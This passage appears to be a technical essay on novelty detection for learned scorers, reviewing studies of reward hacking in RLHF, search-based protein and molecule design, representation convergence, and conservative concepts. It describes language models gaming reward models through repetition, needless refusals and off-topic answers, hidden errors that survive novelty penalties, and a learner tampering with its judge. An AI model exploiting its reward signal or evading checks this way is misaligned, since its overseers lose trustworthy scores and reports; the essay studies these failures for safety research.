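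Conversely, a familiar category can contain difficult examples. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains images of common objects that are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form. Ten recent vision-language models did notably worse on them. The researchers chose the images partly because CLIP-like models had trouble matching them to the right label, so the size of the drop doesn't show how common such images are.

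### What benchmarks and constructed tests can each establish

Unlike constructed tests, benchmarks can estimate how often a category that scientists regard as new is difficult for a model. The estimate depends on how the categories are weighted. The 85% figure for ALIGNN gives each element equal weight, although oxygen, one of the failures, occurs in far more compounds than most elements do. Many benchmarks also measure errors in the quantity people want to predict, not just a detector's AUROC.

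Constructed tests are better at identifying causes, because two chemical elements differ in many ways at once. Li and colleagues examined several properties of the elements and found none that fully explained why hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen are so difficult. Retraining experiments combine some strengths of both approaches. Zhao and Li changed only the encoding, and the CLIP studies changed only the training images, but both tested on real data.

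None of the examples in these test sets was chosen because the model scored it highly, so the average error on held-out oxygen compounds reveals little about the error on the compound a search would pick.

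## Experiments in which a search pushes against a learned scorer

Unlike these benchmarks, some experiments use candidates that a search chose for their high scores, and test whether a measure of novelty can identify which scores to distrust. Some results are encouraging, but they depend on the choice of features and distance, and few of the experiments optimize hard against the novelty measure itself.

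### Why a search is harder than a shifted dataset

In *Is novelty predictable?*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) explain that the distribution of new inputs in protein design depends on the training data, unlike in ordinary dataset shift, because the data shape the model and the model guides the search. They call this feedback covariate shift. For example, if measurement noise inflates the result for one protein, a model trained on that result may overrate the protein's close relatives, and the search will then propose them. A test set that somebody else collected wouldn't be especially likely to contain those relatives.

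Adding a novelty penalty changes which errors the search finds. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of three independent standard normal variables: its true value, an error the penalty can detect, and an error it can't. The table shows the averages for a random candidate and for the highest-scoring of 1,000, with and without a penalty that removes all of the detectable error.

| Candidate | True value | Detectable error | Hidden error |
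|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score of 1,000 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Highest penalised score of 1,000 | 2.29 | 0 | 2.29 |

The penalty raises the selected candidate's true value from 1.87 to 2.29. It also raises the hidden error by the same amount, because the search now selects only for true value and hidden error. The hidden error averages zero on random candidates, so a test on them would not reveal this bias. A longer search still finds better candidates in this example, but it can make the result worse if very large hidden errors are more common than very large true values.

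Measuring novelty in the features from which the scorer computes its score is a partial safeguard. Candidates with identical features get identical scores, so the search can't raise the score without changing the features. But the novelty measure may give little weight to the change that raises the score, and modifying the candidate this way may also lower its true value through something the features omit, as with the missing eleventh coordinate in the linear example.

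### Exploits in a reward model's compressed features

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the scores without improving the answers. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied where reward-hacked answers lie in a reward model's feature space.

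Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and answer into 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from those. For each pair of answers in the human preference data, training maximises

$$\log\sigma\big(r(x^w)-r(x^l)\big)-\beta\sum_{x\in\{x^w,x^l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

Here $x^w$ is the answer people preferred, $x^l$ is the other one, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The features $s$ of an answer follow a normal distribution instead of being a single point. The KL term penalizes that distribution for differing from a standard normal, which limits how much information about the text the features can carry. Encoding details that don't help to predict preferences increases the loss, so training tends to remove them. A larger $\beta$ compresses the features more, and 0.1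 worked best.

The researchers applied RLHF to four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. GPT-4 then labelled their answers as exploits if they were severely repetitive, refused harmless requests out of caution, or went off topic. In InfoRM's features, these exploits lay far from the answers the language model gave before RLHF, while its other answers after RLHF stayed close to those earlier answers. The pattern held for all four models on 15 sets of prompts.

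However, whether the exploits stood apart from ordinary answers depended on the distance measure. For Llama2-7B on one set of prompts, the exploits formed a separate cluster under Mahalanobis distance but overlapped heavily with ordinary answers under Euclidean distance. Under cosine distance, nearly all answers had distances close to zero.

A likely reason is that Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which ordinary answers hardly vary, as it did with Ben, who was light for his height. Other exploits may not differ from ordinary answers in those directions.

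In the features of a standard reward model, trained without compression, the points were more scattered and outliers were not reliably exploits. Miao and colleagues conclude that the outlier pattern is unique to the compressed features, because these keep what matters for preferences and drop the rest.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the comparison is a t-SNE plot rather than detection rates, and two-dimensional plots can badly misrepresent which points are outliers. The number of features may also explain part of the difference. Llama2-7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so an unusual value in one of them has little effect on the total distance. To separate the two explanations, one could compress the standard model's features to 128 numbers without regard to preferences and repeat the test.

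The labels also limit the result because GPT-4 was looking for repetition, needless refusals and digressions, which are easy to spot. It would probably have labelled an answer as normal if the answer earned its high score with a fluent but false argument. The study could therefore show that familiar exploits are outliers without showing that exploits in general are.

### When the distance becomes part of the objective

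Miao and colleagues use the distance in two ways, the first of which is as an alarm. If the features of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution, so each new answer can be assigned a p-value. The alarm tracks the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01. When the researchers optimised against a standard reward model, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping when the share rose gave better answers than continuing.

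The p-values are hard to interpret. Before computing them, the researchers removed ordinary answers that were far from the rest, to make the distribution closer to normal. They also applied a mapping to make exploits stand out more. A threshold of 0.01 therefore may not flag 1% of ordinary answers, although the trend during training can still be informative.

These exploits also came from a search that was not penalized for setting off the alarm. The language model was trained to score highly on a standard reward model, and the researchers inspected the results in InfoRM's features afterwards.

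The second use is a harder test of the Mahalanobis distance, because the search can adapt to it. The researchers trained the model to maximize InfoRM's score minus $\gamma$ times the distance, so an exploit whose features resembled those of ordinary answers would escape the penalty. They compared the resulting answers with those from InfoRM alone and from InfoRM with a KL penalty. The KL penalty is the usual method, and it keeps the probabilities of individual tokens close to those of the starting model. The table gives the distance penalty's win, tie and loss percentages on Llama2-7B, as judged by GPT-4.

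| Prompts | Against no penalty | Against the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 |
| AlpacaFarm (general requests) | 28.6 / 43.8 / 27.6 | 40.6 / 40.8 / 18.6 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (unsafe requests) | 41.3 / 40.6 / 18.1 | 31.5 / 41.2 / 27.3 |

On the two general sets, InfoRM alone already showed little hacking, and adding the distance penalty made almost no difference. The distance penalty still did better than the KL penalty there, which suggests that the KL penalty was limiting useful changes. On the two safety sets, the distance penalty clearly improved on InfoRM alone and did slightly better than the KL penalty.

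The paper also shows that the answers formed a compact cluster after training with the distance penalty. This is weak evidence that the exploits were gone, because the penalty pulls answers together in those features whether or not they are good. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence, but GPT-4 also supplied the exploit labels, so an exploit that GPT-4 can't detect would go unnoticed in both the labels and the judgments.

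The researchers also derive the penalty from the theory of pessimism. The derivation assumes that the score is linear in the features and that the preference data come from the same distribution as the starting model's answers. In the experiments, InfoRM computes its score with a small neural network. The preference data are a public Anthropic dataset, while the starting model was trained on different conversations. The distance thus measures novelty relative to the starting model's answers, which may differ from the preference data used to train the reward model.

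### Choosing among 512 answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues measure novelty by prediction error instead of distance. They take the features that a frozen reward model computes in its tenth layer, $T(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. A second network, $P_\theta$, learns to predict these features from the same text, using only typical answers. Its predictions should be good for answers like those it trained on and poor for others, so the method subtracts the squared error from the reward model's score $\hat r$:

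$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\left\|P_\theta(x,y)-T(x,y)\right\|^2 .$$

This reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a system for reaching situations where its predictions are poor. The researchers call their version caution.

They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems whose answers are easy to check. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and the method chose one. The second network had trained on the same language model's answers to other GSM8K problems, with no information about which were correct. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialised network. The table shows the accuracy of the answers chosen from the full 512.

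| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Reward model's features | Random network's features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score only) | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 (penalty only) | 79.8% | 72.9% |

When answers were chosen by score alone, accuracy peaked at 78.9% and then fell to 71.2% as the number of answers to choose from grew, the usual sign of reward hacking. A penalty based on the reward model's features prevented most of the fall. A penalty based on the random network's features, at the same weight of 0.8, prevented much less of it. Both penalties use the same method and differ mainly in the representation, so this is among the clearest evidence that the choice of representation matters in a search.

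In the last row, the weight of 1 removes the reward model's score completely, so the combined score is evidently $(1-\lambda)\hat r$ minus $\lambda$ times the error. Accuracy in that row was still 79.8%, only 1.2 points below the best result. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing answers typical of the language model, and little came from combining typicality with the reward model's score.

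Some of that typicality comes from format. The prompt asked for the final number on a marked last line, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out answers that don't follow this format. In one of their examples, a long, wrong answer without the marked line ranked first of 1,000 by score and 996th after they applied the penalty. The penalty helped here, but the answer may have dropped because the line was missing rather than because the reasoning was faulty.

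Results on harder tasks are consistent with this interpretation. The researchers applied the same penalty, still trained only on GSM8K answers, to MATH-500, which has more difficult maths problems, and to BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

| Method of choosing among 512 answers | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Score and penalty | 10.1% | 11.0% |
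| Penalty only | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Adding the reward model's score to the penalty made the choice worse on both. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model is so unreliable on these tasks that it mostly rewards superficial features. That explains the score's poor results but not the penalty's success, since the penalty had never trained on such problems either. Perhaps the penalty still recognised a familiar style of answer. In that case, its success on BIG-Bench Hard would be little evidence that it can detect unfamiliar content.

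Further experiments varied the network that predicts the features. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but their final accuracy was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. A predictor that is too good also predicts the features of unfamiliar answers well, so its error no longer indicates novelty. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor basis for choosing the predictor.

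Deeper features also seemed to help. Final accuracy rose from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten, but the test used only 100 problems, so the smaller differences between depths could be chance.

Choosing among 512 answers is also a fairly weak search. The language model wrote each answer without reference to the penalty, and nothing adjusted the answers to lower the prediction error, as reinforcement learning or a gradient-based search could. The paper's theorem doesn't settle what would happen under such a search, because it assumes that the reward model is exactly right about the part of each answer that lies in the directions the typical data occupy, and that its errors come only from the other directions. Under that assumption, every error comes with detectable novelty, so the hidden error in the toy example is zero.

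### When distance and disagreement point in opposite directions

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, surprisingly, the scores differ more for answers closer to the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on human preferences using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They made three versions, setting $\beta$, which controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour, to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version further against the average score of three smaller reward models and measured its true performance on GSM8K.

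| $\beta$ | Cosine distance from the reward data | Disagreement between reward models | Reported hacking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The most conservative version wrote answers closer to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed more about its answers and the reported damage was greatest. If this is right, a rule that accepts answers with a small cosine distance from that data would favour the version most prone to reward hacking.

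Closeness by this measure could mislead, because Sahoo and colleagues measured the distance to the average of the training features rather than to the nearest training example. Suppose half of the training answers point 60 degrees to one side of the average direction and half point 60 degrees to the other. An answer that points exactly along the average has a cosine distance of 0 from it, while every training answer has a distance of 0.5. The new answer looks more typical than any training answer, even though it resembles none of them. Three reward models could easily disagree about such an answer.

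The experiment is too small to show that this happened. It covers three settings of $\beta$, one family of models and one task, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between $\beta$ and damage with a p-value below 0.05, but three values in random order line up perfectly in a given direction one time in six. The distance and the disagreement also seem to have been measured on different answers, since the published procedure measures distance before the further training and disagreement during it.

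The measure of damage is fragile too. It divides the average score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up the positive differences. For the least conservative version, the difference fell as low as −3 million. That could happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide the later accuracy by about $10^{-7}$. In all three runs the difference was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means that true performance grew more than the score did.

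The three versions differed in their later training as well as their initial training, because the penalty for changing the model then was proportional to $\beta$.

The paper's explanation conflicts with its own proof and measurements. Its conclusion states that conservative training pushes answers out of the reward models' training distribution, but the measured distance shrank. The paper also proposes that a larger $\beta$ makes answers less varied, but the proof derives the reverse, and the measured variety was nearly the same in all three versions. The study is best read as an example of two novelty measures giving different rankings, rather than as evidence that conservative training generally makes hacking worse.

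### Designing proteins and molecules from a fixed dataset

A laboratory that can test each round of designs will eventually discover where its model is wrong. Offline design uses only a fixed dataset, so no new measurements can correct the model. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) argues that estimating uncertainty therefore matters even more in offline design.

Fannjiang and Listgarten argue that a protein with a property value nobody has observed must have a new sequence, so the search has to leave the region where the model is most trustworthy. They treat novelty as a matter of degree. Models may already be fairly reliable for small improvements on known proteins, but a protein that catalyses an entirely new kind of reaction is much harder to predict.

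One response is to retrain the model with more weight on the training examples that resemble the designs. This reduces the effective sample size, and the reduction grows as the two distributions separate. Suppose the designs differ from the training data by half a standard deviation in each of 20 independent, normally distributed features. After reweighting, 10,000 training examples have an effective sample size of only about 67. If the representation keeps just one of those features, the effective sample size is about 7,800. Fannjiang and Listgarten mention mapping proteins into features where the shift is milder. This helps only if the discarded features don't affect the property being predicted.

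The weights require the density ratio between designs and training data, which is hard to estimate reliably in the high-dimensional space of protein sequences. Training a classifier to tell the two groups apart is often more efficient than estimating each density separately, because the classifier learns which features distinguish them and can ignore the rest. Unusually, designers can also generate as many designs on a computer as the classifier needs. But the features that distinguish designs from training data may not be the ones that determine how well a protein works.

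With a good density ratio, conformal prediction can give intervals that contain the true value for, say, 90% of designs. These intervals depend on how the search chose its designs, whereas the usual Bayesian uncertainty for a protein is the same however the search found it. The guarantee is an average over designs and training sets, so it would still hold if the intervals missed the true value for all of the top-scoring tenth, which are the designs a laboratory would want to make. Fannjiang and Listgarten therefore suggest using the intervals to choose between search methods rather than between individual proteins.

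They see more promise in knowledge from outside the training data. For many proteins, most of a mutation's effect is independent of the other mutations, and interactions among several positions are rare. A model that builds this in can stay accurate farther from its training data. Physics-based models may be less accurate near the data but lose less accuracy with distance.

Practical methods often use simpler limits. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) scores candidates with ten neural networks. In its task based on green fluorescent protein, it also reverses any mutation that would take a sequence more than ten changes from the natural one. For a protein of 238 amino acids, this limit still allows about $8\times10^{29}$ sequences. It also counts every substitution equally, although a substitution in the part that emits light can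 destroy the glow, while one elsewhere may have no effect.

The same issue arises with any distance measure. *Why risk matters for protein binder design* (2025), a benchmark of search methods for proteins, represents sequences as one-hot codes or as embeddings from a protein language model. In a one-hot code, all single substitutions are equally far from the original. In an embedding, the distances differ, but they reflect patterns in natural proteins, which may have little to do with binding to the target. An uncertainty estimate that grows with distance will therefore steer the search differently in each representation.

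*Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) tested penalties in a simulation where a language model proposed small molecules and a noisy predictor scored how well each dissolves in fat compared with water. Distance served as the measure of uncertainty. Methods that accounted for uncertainty moved quickly to low-uncertainty molecules and produced fewer false hits, meaning molecules that only seemed to meet the target. The noisy score alone also led the search to low-uncertainty molecules eventually, but this took longer when the search started farther away. The simulation supports penalising distance when distance tracks the predictor's errors. It can't show which distance measure a chemist should choose for real molecules, because it uses distance to represent uncertainty.

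Benchmarks with real data have a related problem, because nobody has measured most of the designs a search proposes. In the protocol that *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* describes, a second model trained on hidden data supplies the "true" values. If that model and the scorer share an error, the benchmark counts an exploit as a success. *Why risk matters for protein binder design* mentions another approach, which gives each mutant the measured value of the closest sequence in the data. A design one substitution away from a working protein then counts as working, even if that substitution would destroy its function.

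## Comparisons between models: do they agree on what is near what?

In these experiments, whether a candidate looked typical depended on the chosen features. A critic could reply that the choice isn't arbitrary because some features describe the world better than others. On this view, there is a best space for judging whether an input is familiar. If independently trained models all learn that space, people protecting a scorer could use it without designing it. Philosophers have long argued about whether any features are privileged, and machine learning researchers have compared which inputs different models treat as similar.

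### Natural kinds and natural properties

Watanabe and Goodman showed that counting shared properties doesn't determine which things are alike. W. V. Quine thought that science gradually works this out. People are born with a sense of similarity, which Quine called an innate quality space. Khalidi, in *Naturalizing Kinds*, quotes Quine's remark that colour is "king" in this space but "undistinguished in cosmic circles". Chemists compare molecules instead of colour, and biologists compare ancestry or genes. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine counts things as similar in this scientific sense to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine". By that standard, Goodman's glass of acid is very different from water, though they look the same.

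Evidence can force such revisions. "Vertebrate" once meant an animal with a spinal column, but biologists now define the group mainly by common descent, and some of its members have no vertebrae.

This is a good reason to think that some representations are better than others, but not that there is a single best one. Quine expected each science to have its own standard of similarity. Khalidi also discusses an example from John Stuart Mill, in which a zoologist sorts fossils by family and a geologist sorts them by period. Two fossils can be close for the zoologist and far apart for the geologist without either of them being wrong.

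In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) looked for a standard of similarity that doesn't vary with the purpose. He counts every class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, so any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Only a small minority of these properties are natural, meaning that sharing them makes things resemble one another and that they are relevant to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, Lewis would rank negative charge as far more natural than the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

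Philosophers disagree about whether we need this distinction. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to modify Lewis's other theories so that they no longer depend on perfectly natural properties. Even if Lewis is right, he gives no procedure for finding the natural properties in a dataset, and the designer of a detector needs one.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth turned a similar idea into a claim that experiments could test. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he considers which information about one part of the world is relevant far away. For example, to predict how a gas will push on a distant piston, you need its temperature, pressure and volume but not the position of every molecule. He hypothesizes that most human concepts are low-dimensional summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learners converge on approximately the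 same ones.

The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* is a weaker alternative based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins look alike because they faced similar pressures, not because every animal tends towards that shape. Learners may likewise converge because their environments and training are similar, and a change in either could end the agreement. If so, agreement about ordinary inputs is little reason to expect agreement about the strange ones a search produces.

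### How a nearest-neighbour overlap score works

Two models may use different numbers of features, so we can't compare their features directly. But we can give both models the same $n$ inputs and compare which inputs each treats as close. Let $N_k^a(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in model $a$, and $N_k^b(i)$ those in model $b$. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours the models have in common:

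$$m_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|N_k^a(i)\cap N_k^b(i)\right|}{k}$$

Suppose we have eight captioned photographs. Four show a cat or a dog, either asleep or running, and four show a car or a bus, either parked or moving. We give the photographs to an image model and the captions to a language model. With $k = 1$, the nearest neighbours in each model might be as follows.

| Query | Image model | Language model | Overlap |
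|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping cat | Sleeping dog | Running cat | 0 |
| Running cat | Running dog | Sleeping cat | 0 |
| Sleeping dog | Sleeping cat | Running dog | 0 |
| Running dog | Running cat | Sleeping dog | 0 |
| Parked car | Moving car | Moving car | 1 |
| Moving car | Parked car | Parked car | 1 |
| Parked bus | Moving bus | Moving bus | 1 |
| Moving bus | Parked bus | Parked bus | 1 |

The score is 4/8, or 0.5. If both models place every animal and every vehicle closer to all the others in its own category than to anything in the other category, then with $k = 3$ every list matches and the score is 1. Random neighbours would give 0.14 with $k = 1$ and 0.43 with $k = 3$. The score therefore measures agreement about broad categories or about details, depending on $k$.

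The score can also fall below 1 when two representations contain the same information. For example, if three otherwise identical rods are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 centimetres wide, the middle rod is closest to the widest one by width but closest to the narrowest by stiffness.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

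"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 image models. Those that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other about which images were close than weaker models did. The paper then compared image models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. But the agreement score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

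One of their explanations is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so training on more tasks leaves models less freedom. They also prove convergence in an idealised world. There, certain learners end up with features whose dot product, apart from a constant, equals the pointwise mutual information of two observations:

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If cats and sofas each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.1%, they co-occur ten times as often as they would by chance, and the value is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The proof assumes that each kind of observation captures the underlying events without losing information. In that case, pictures and text have the same co-occurrence statistics and lead to the same similarities.

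Real observations lose information. Huh and colleagues note that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a preliminary test, image and language models agreed more when captions were more detailed, as we would expect if missing information limits agreement. Huh and colleagues also accept that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original comparison of pictures with text showed only coarse agreement, because it used 1,024 pairs. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a larger one, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for an image model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

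The researchers kept the 1,024 queries but enlarged the collection in which the models looked for neighbours.

| Collection | Score with $k = 1$ | Score with $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues give this ratio as about 800, which would fit a collection of one million. The agreement is therefore real, but they point out that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When they enlarged $k$ in proportion to the collection, the score stayed stable. Scores between models that handle the same type of data also stayed stable as the collection grew, so a larger collection doesn't by itself destroy agreement. Stronger language models tended to align better, but this trend levelled off among recent ones.

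In novelty detection, an image model and a language model would therefore probably agree that a truck is unlike a set of cats. They are much less useful for detecting finer differences, which a search among similar candidates often exploits.

### Disagreement about how to measure agreement

Scores can also rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two such reasons. First, the baseline score for unrelated representations depends on how many features they have. Second, researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more pairs. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600. After correcting for both effects, the paper still found agreement about local neighbourhoods, but most of the evidence for agreement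 about overall geometry disappeared. The paper calls the remaining, weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

The later paper *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) challenges that conclusion. It reports that models agree beyond neighbourhoods, on the "spanning structure" that connects the whole dataset, although they agree much less about distances, which is a stricter test. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the overlap between spanning trees mostly repeats the overlap between single nearest neighbours. This is mathematically expected, because the spanning tree with the least total length always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

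*From Plato to Aristotle* also shows that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can itself remove signs of global agreement, so whether models converge globally is still open. It ranks the possible criteria from weak to strict and places neighbour overlap, the source of most of the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, near the weak end.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that embeddings depend on the inputs as well as the models, and says the models alone are unlikely to explain the alignment. An alignment score measured on Wikipedia pictures therefore can't show that the same models would agree about images from a search.

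These disputes are a reason to doubt that comparing models will remove the need to choose a representation. To decide whether two models share a space, researchers have to pick a similarity measure, and different measures give different results.

### Models of matter on familiar and unfamiliar structures

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins on mostly familiar and mostly unfamiliar inputs. Some of the models use chemical formulas written as text, while others use the three-dimensional positions of atoms.

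Models with different inputs agreed noticeably about small molecules, and models of protein sequences agreed with models of protein structures nearly twice as strongly. Among models that predict the energy of materials, those with smaller errors had embeddings more similar to the best model's. The intrinsic dimension of the embeddings was similar across models, at about 5 for simple molecules and about 10 for two more varied datasets. These results fit the hypothesis that good models learn similar low-dimensional summaries.

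The researchers then compared embeddings of inorganic materials from a dataset used to train many of the models with embeddings of large molecules unlike most of the models' training data. The results only partly matched the expected pattern of agreement on the materials and disagreement on the molecules, which would have made disagreement between models a useful warning.

The models agreed more about close neighbours for the familiar materials than for the unfamiliar molecules. By two other measures, they agreed more about the molecules, even though nearly all of them performed poorly there. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto similar representations that lacked important information. On familiar materials, the most similar models were those trained on the same data, but on unfamiliar molecules they were those with the same architecture. This suggests that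 the agreement on the molecules came partly from the design of the networks.

The results are compatible because the measures differ in how strictly they define closeness. The local measure used only each structure's 25 nearest neighbours among 50,000. Information imbalance, one of the other two measures, takes a structure's nearest neighbour in one model and finds its rank in the other. If that rank averages 500, the result is 0.02 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means none. The models then look nearly identical by this measure, although a neighbour ranked 500th is far outside the top 25.

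The third measure, distance correlation, compares all the distances in one model with those in the other. If two models separate unfamiliar molecules mainly by size, both will place small molecules far from large ones, and the correlation can be high even if neither model captures what distinguishes molecules of the same size.

A detector could still look up a candidate's neighbours in several models and flag the candidate when the lists differ. The study gives this some support, since local agreement was lower on unfamiliar molecules. But it compared whole datasets and didn't test whether disagreement about a single structure predicts a large error. A few of the models had also trained on molecules, so the molecules weren't equally unfamiliar to all of them. In the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, however, reward models disagreed more about answers closer to their training data.

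Agreement between models is an even less reliable sign of safety, because models that have lost the same information will agree. Anyone who relied on the global measures here would have trusted the models more on the molecules they handled badly.

### Shared features can omit what the objective depends on

Even if independently trained models agreed on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, their shared features could be the wrong ones for a particular objective. If every model omits the eleventh coordinate from the earlier example, they will all give the bad candidate the same ordinary neighbours, and the overlap score can be perfect.

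Training on more tasks makes such omissions less likely but doesn't rule them out. A representation that supports a thousand tasks has to keep the information those tasks require, but a new task may need other information.

Lewis's natural properties might not help either. He lists "owned by Fred" among the supposed properties that are too unnatural to count as genuine universals. Two new coins can have the same metal, mass and shape while only one belongs to Fred, and that difference matters most to someone who wants to avoid theft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a natural kind reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. But many objectives, such as writing a helpful answer or designing a safe drug, are defined by human interests.

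Wentworth's hypothesis faces a similar difficulty. A trace of poison hardly changes a gas's temperature, pressure or volume, so a summary made of those three quantities can predict a piston's motion very well but omit what matters to a person in the room. A defender could answer that the poison's effect on people is also relevant far away, so a better summary would include it. That seems right, but then the summary depends on which distant effects we care about.

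### Conservative concepts

To reduce the damage when examples leave the intended concept unclear, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed choosing a rule that is simple but accepts as few things as possible (Arbital, *Conservative concept boundary*). Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept and 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" fits, but "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and accepts far fewer numbers. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts even fewer, but it isn't simple and it allows nothing new.

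In the main example, a system sees five good burritos and five things that aren't burritos, then must make a burrito that is safe to eat. Unless the examples include poisoned burritos, a rule that only separates the two groups need not exclude poison. Adding one poisoned example might teach the system to avoid that poison but not another. A conservative rule would keep the new burrito close to the good ones in other ways too, including ways nobody thought to mention.

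Arbital notes that comparing images is not enough, because a poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one. The boundary has to enclose the burritos that cause the images, so the system must represent what a burrito contains before a conservative rule can exclude the poisoned ones.

The rule must also be simple, and what counts as simple depends on the available concepts, as the "grue" example showed. A conservative rule can still be too broad. The seven answers about numbers also fit the rule "leaves a remainder of 3 or 5 when divided by 8". If the person meant that rule, "primes between 3 and 19" is too broad because it includes 7 and 17.

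Yudkowsky worried that a powerful search might find a dangerous instance within the conservative boundary. This is the same problem as the hidden error that survives a novelty penalty. One suggested safeguard is to show people any unusual step in a plan before carrying it out. Another is to treat a candidate as exceptional if it is the only conservative one with the property the search targets.

In a reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) questions whether conservative concepts need separate work. He is pessimistic about simply hoping that a system extends "burrito" the way we intended. But he argues that if some process can correctly judge a burrito, given enough time, a learner rewarded by that process already has a reason to stick to things that are definitely burritos. Avoiding mistakes can then be left to the learner.

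Yudkowsky asked whether the learner could tamper with the judge, or use a poison that the judge's builders didn't know about. Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more powerful than the system it judges. If it checks 1% of the burritos, it can put 50 times as much effort into each as the producer did, and still use only half the producer's total effort. He acknowledged that building a good enough judge was a large open problem.

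Christiano's approach requires access to something close to the objective, and a search against a fixed scorer lacks that access. The approach is attractive when a laboratory can make a few measurements, since ten compounds of a missing element were enough to correct much of a materials model's error.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, studied what happens to a goal when the features used to define it no longer fit together. He called this model splintering.

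Suppose a system learns to count red objects, and every training object is either a red cube or a blue egg. The system at first records only colour, then gets a new model of the world that also includes shape. Counting red objects, counting cubes, and giving half a point for being red and half for being a cube all reproduce the original scores on the training objects. For a blue cube, they give 0, 1 and 0.5. The goal has splintered, because several natural ways of extending it to the new model disagree.

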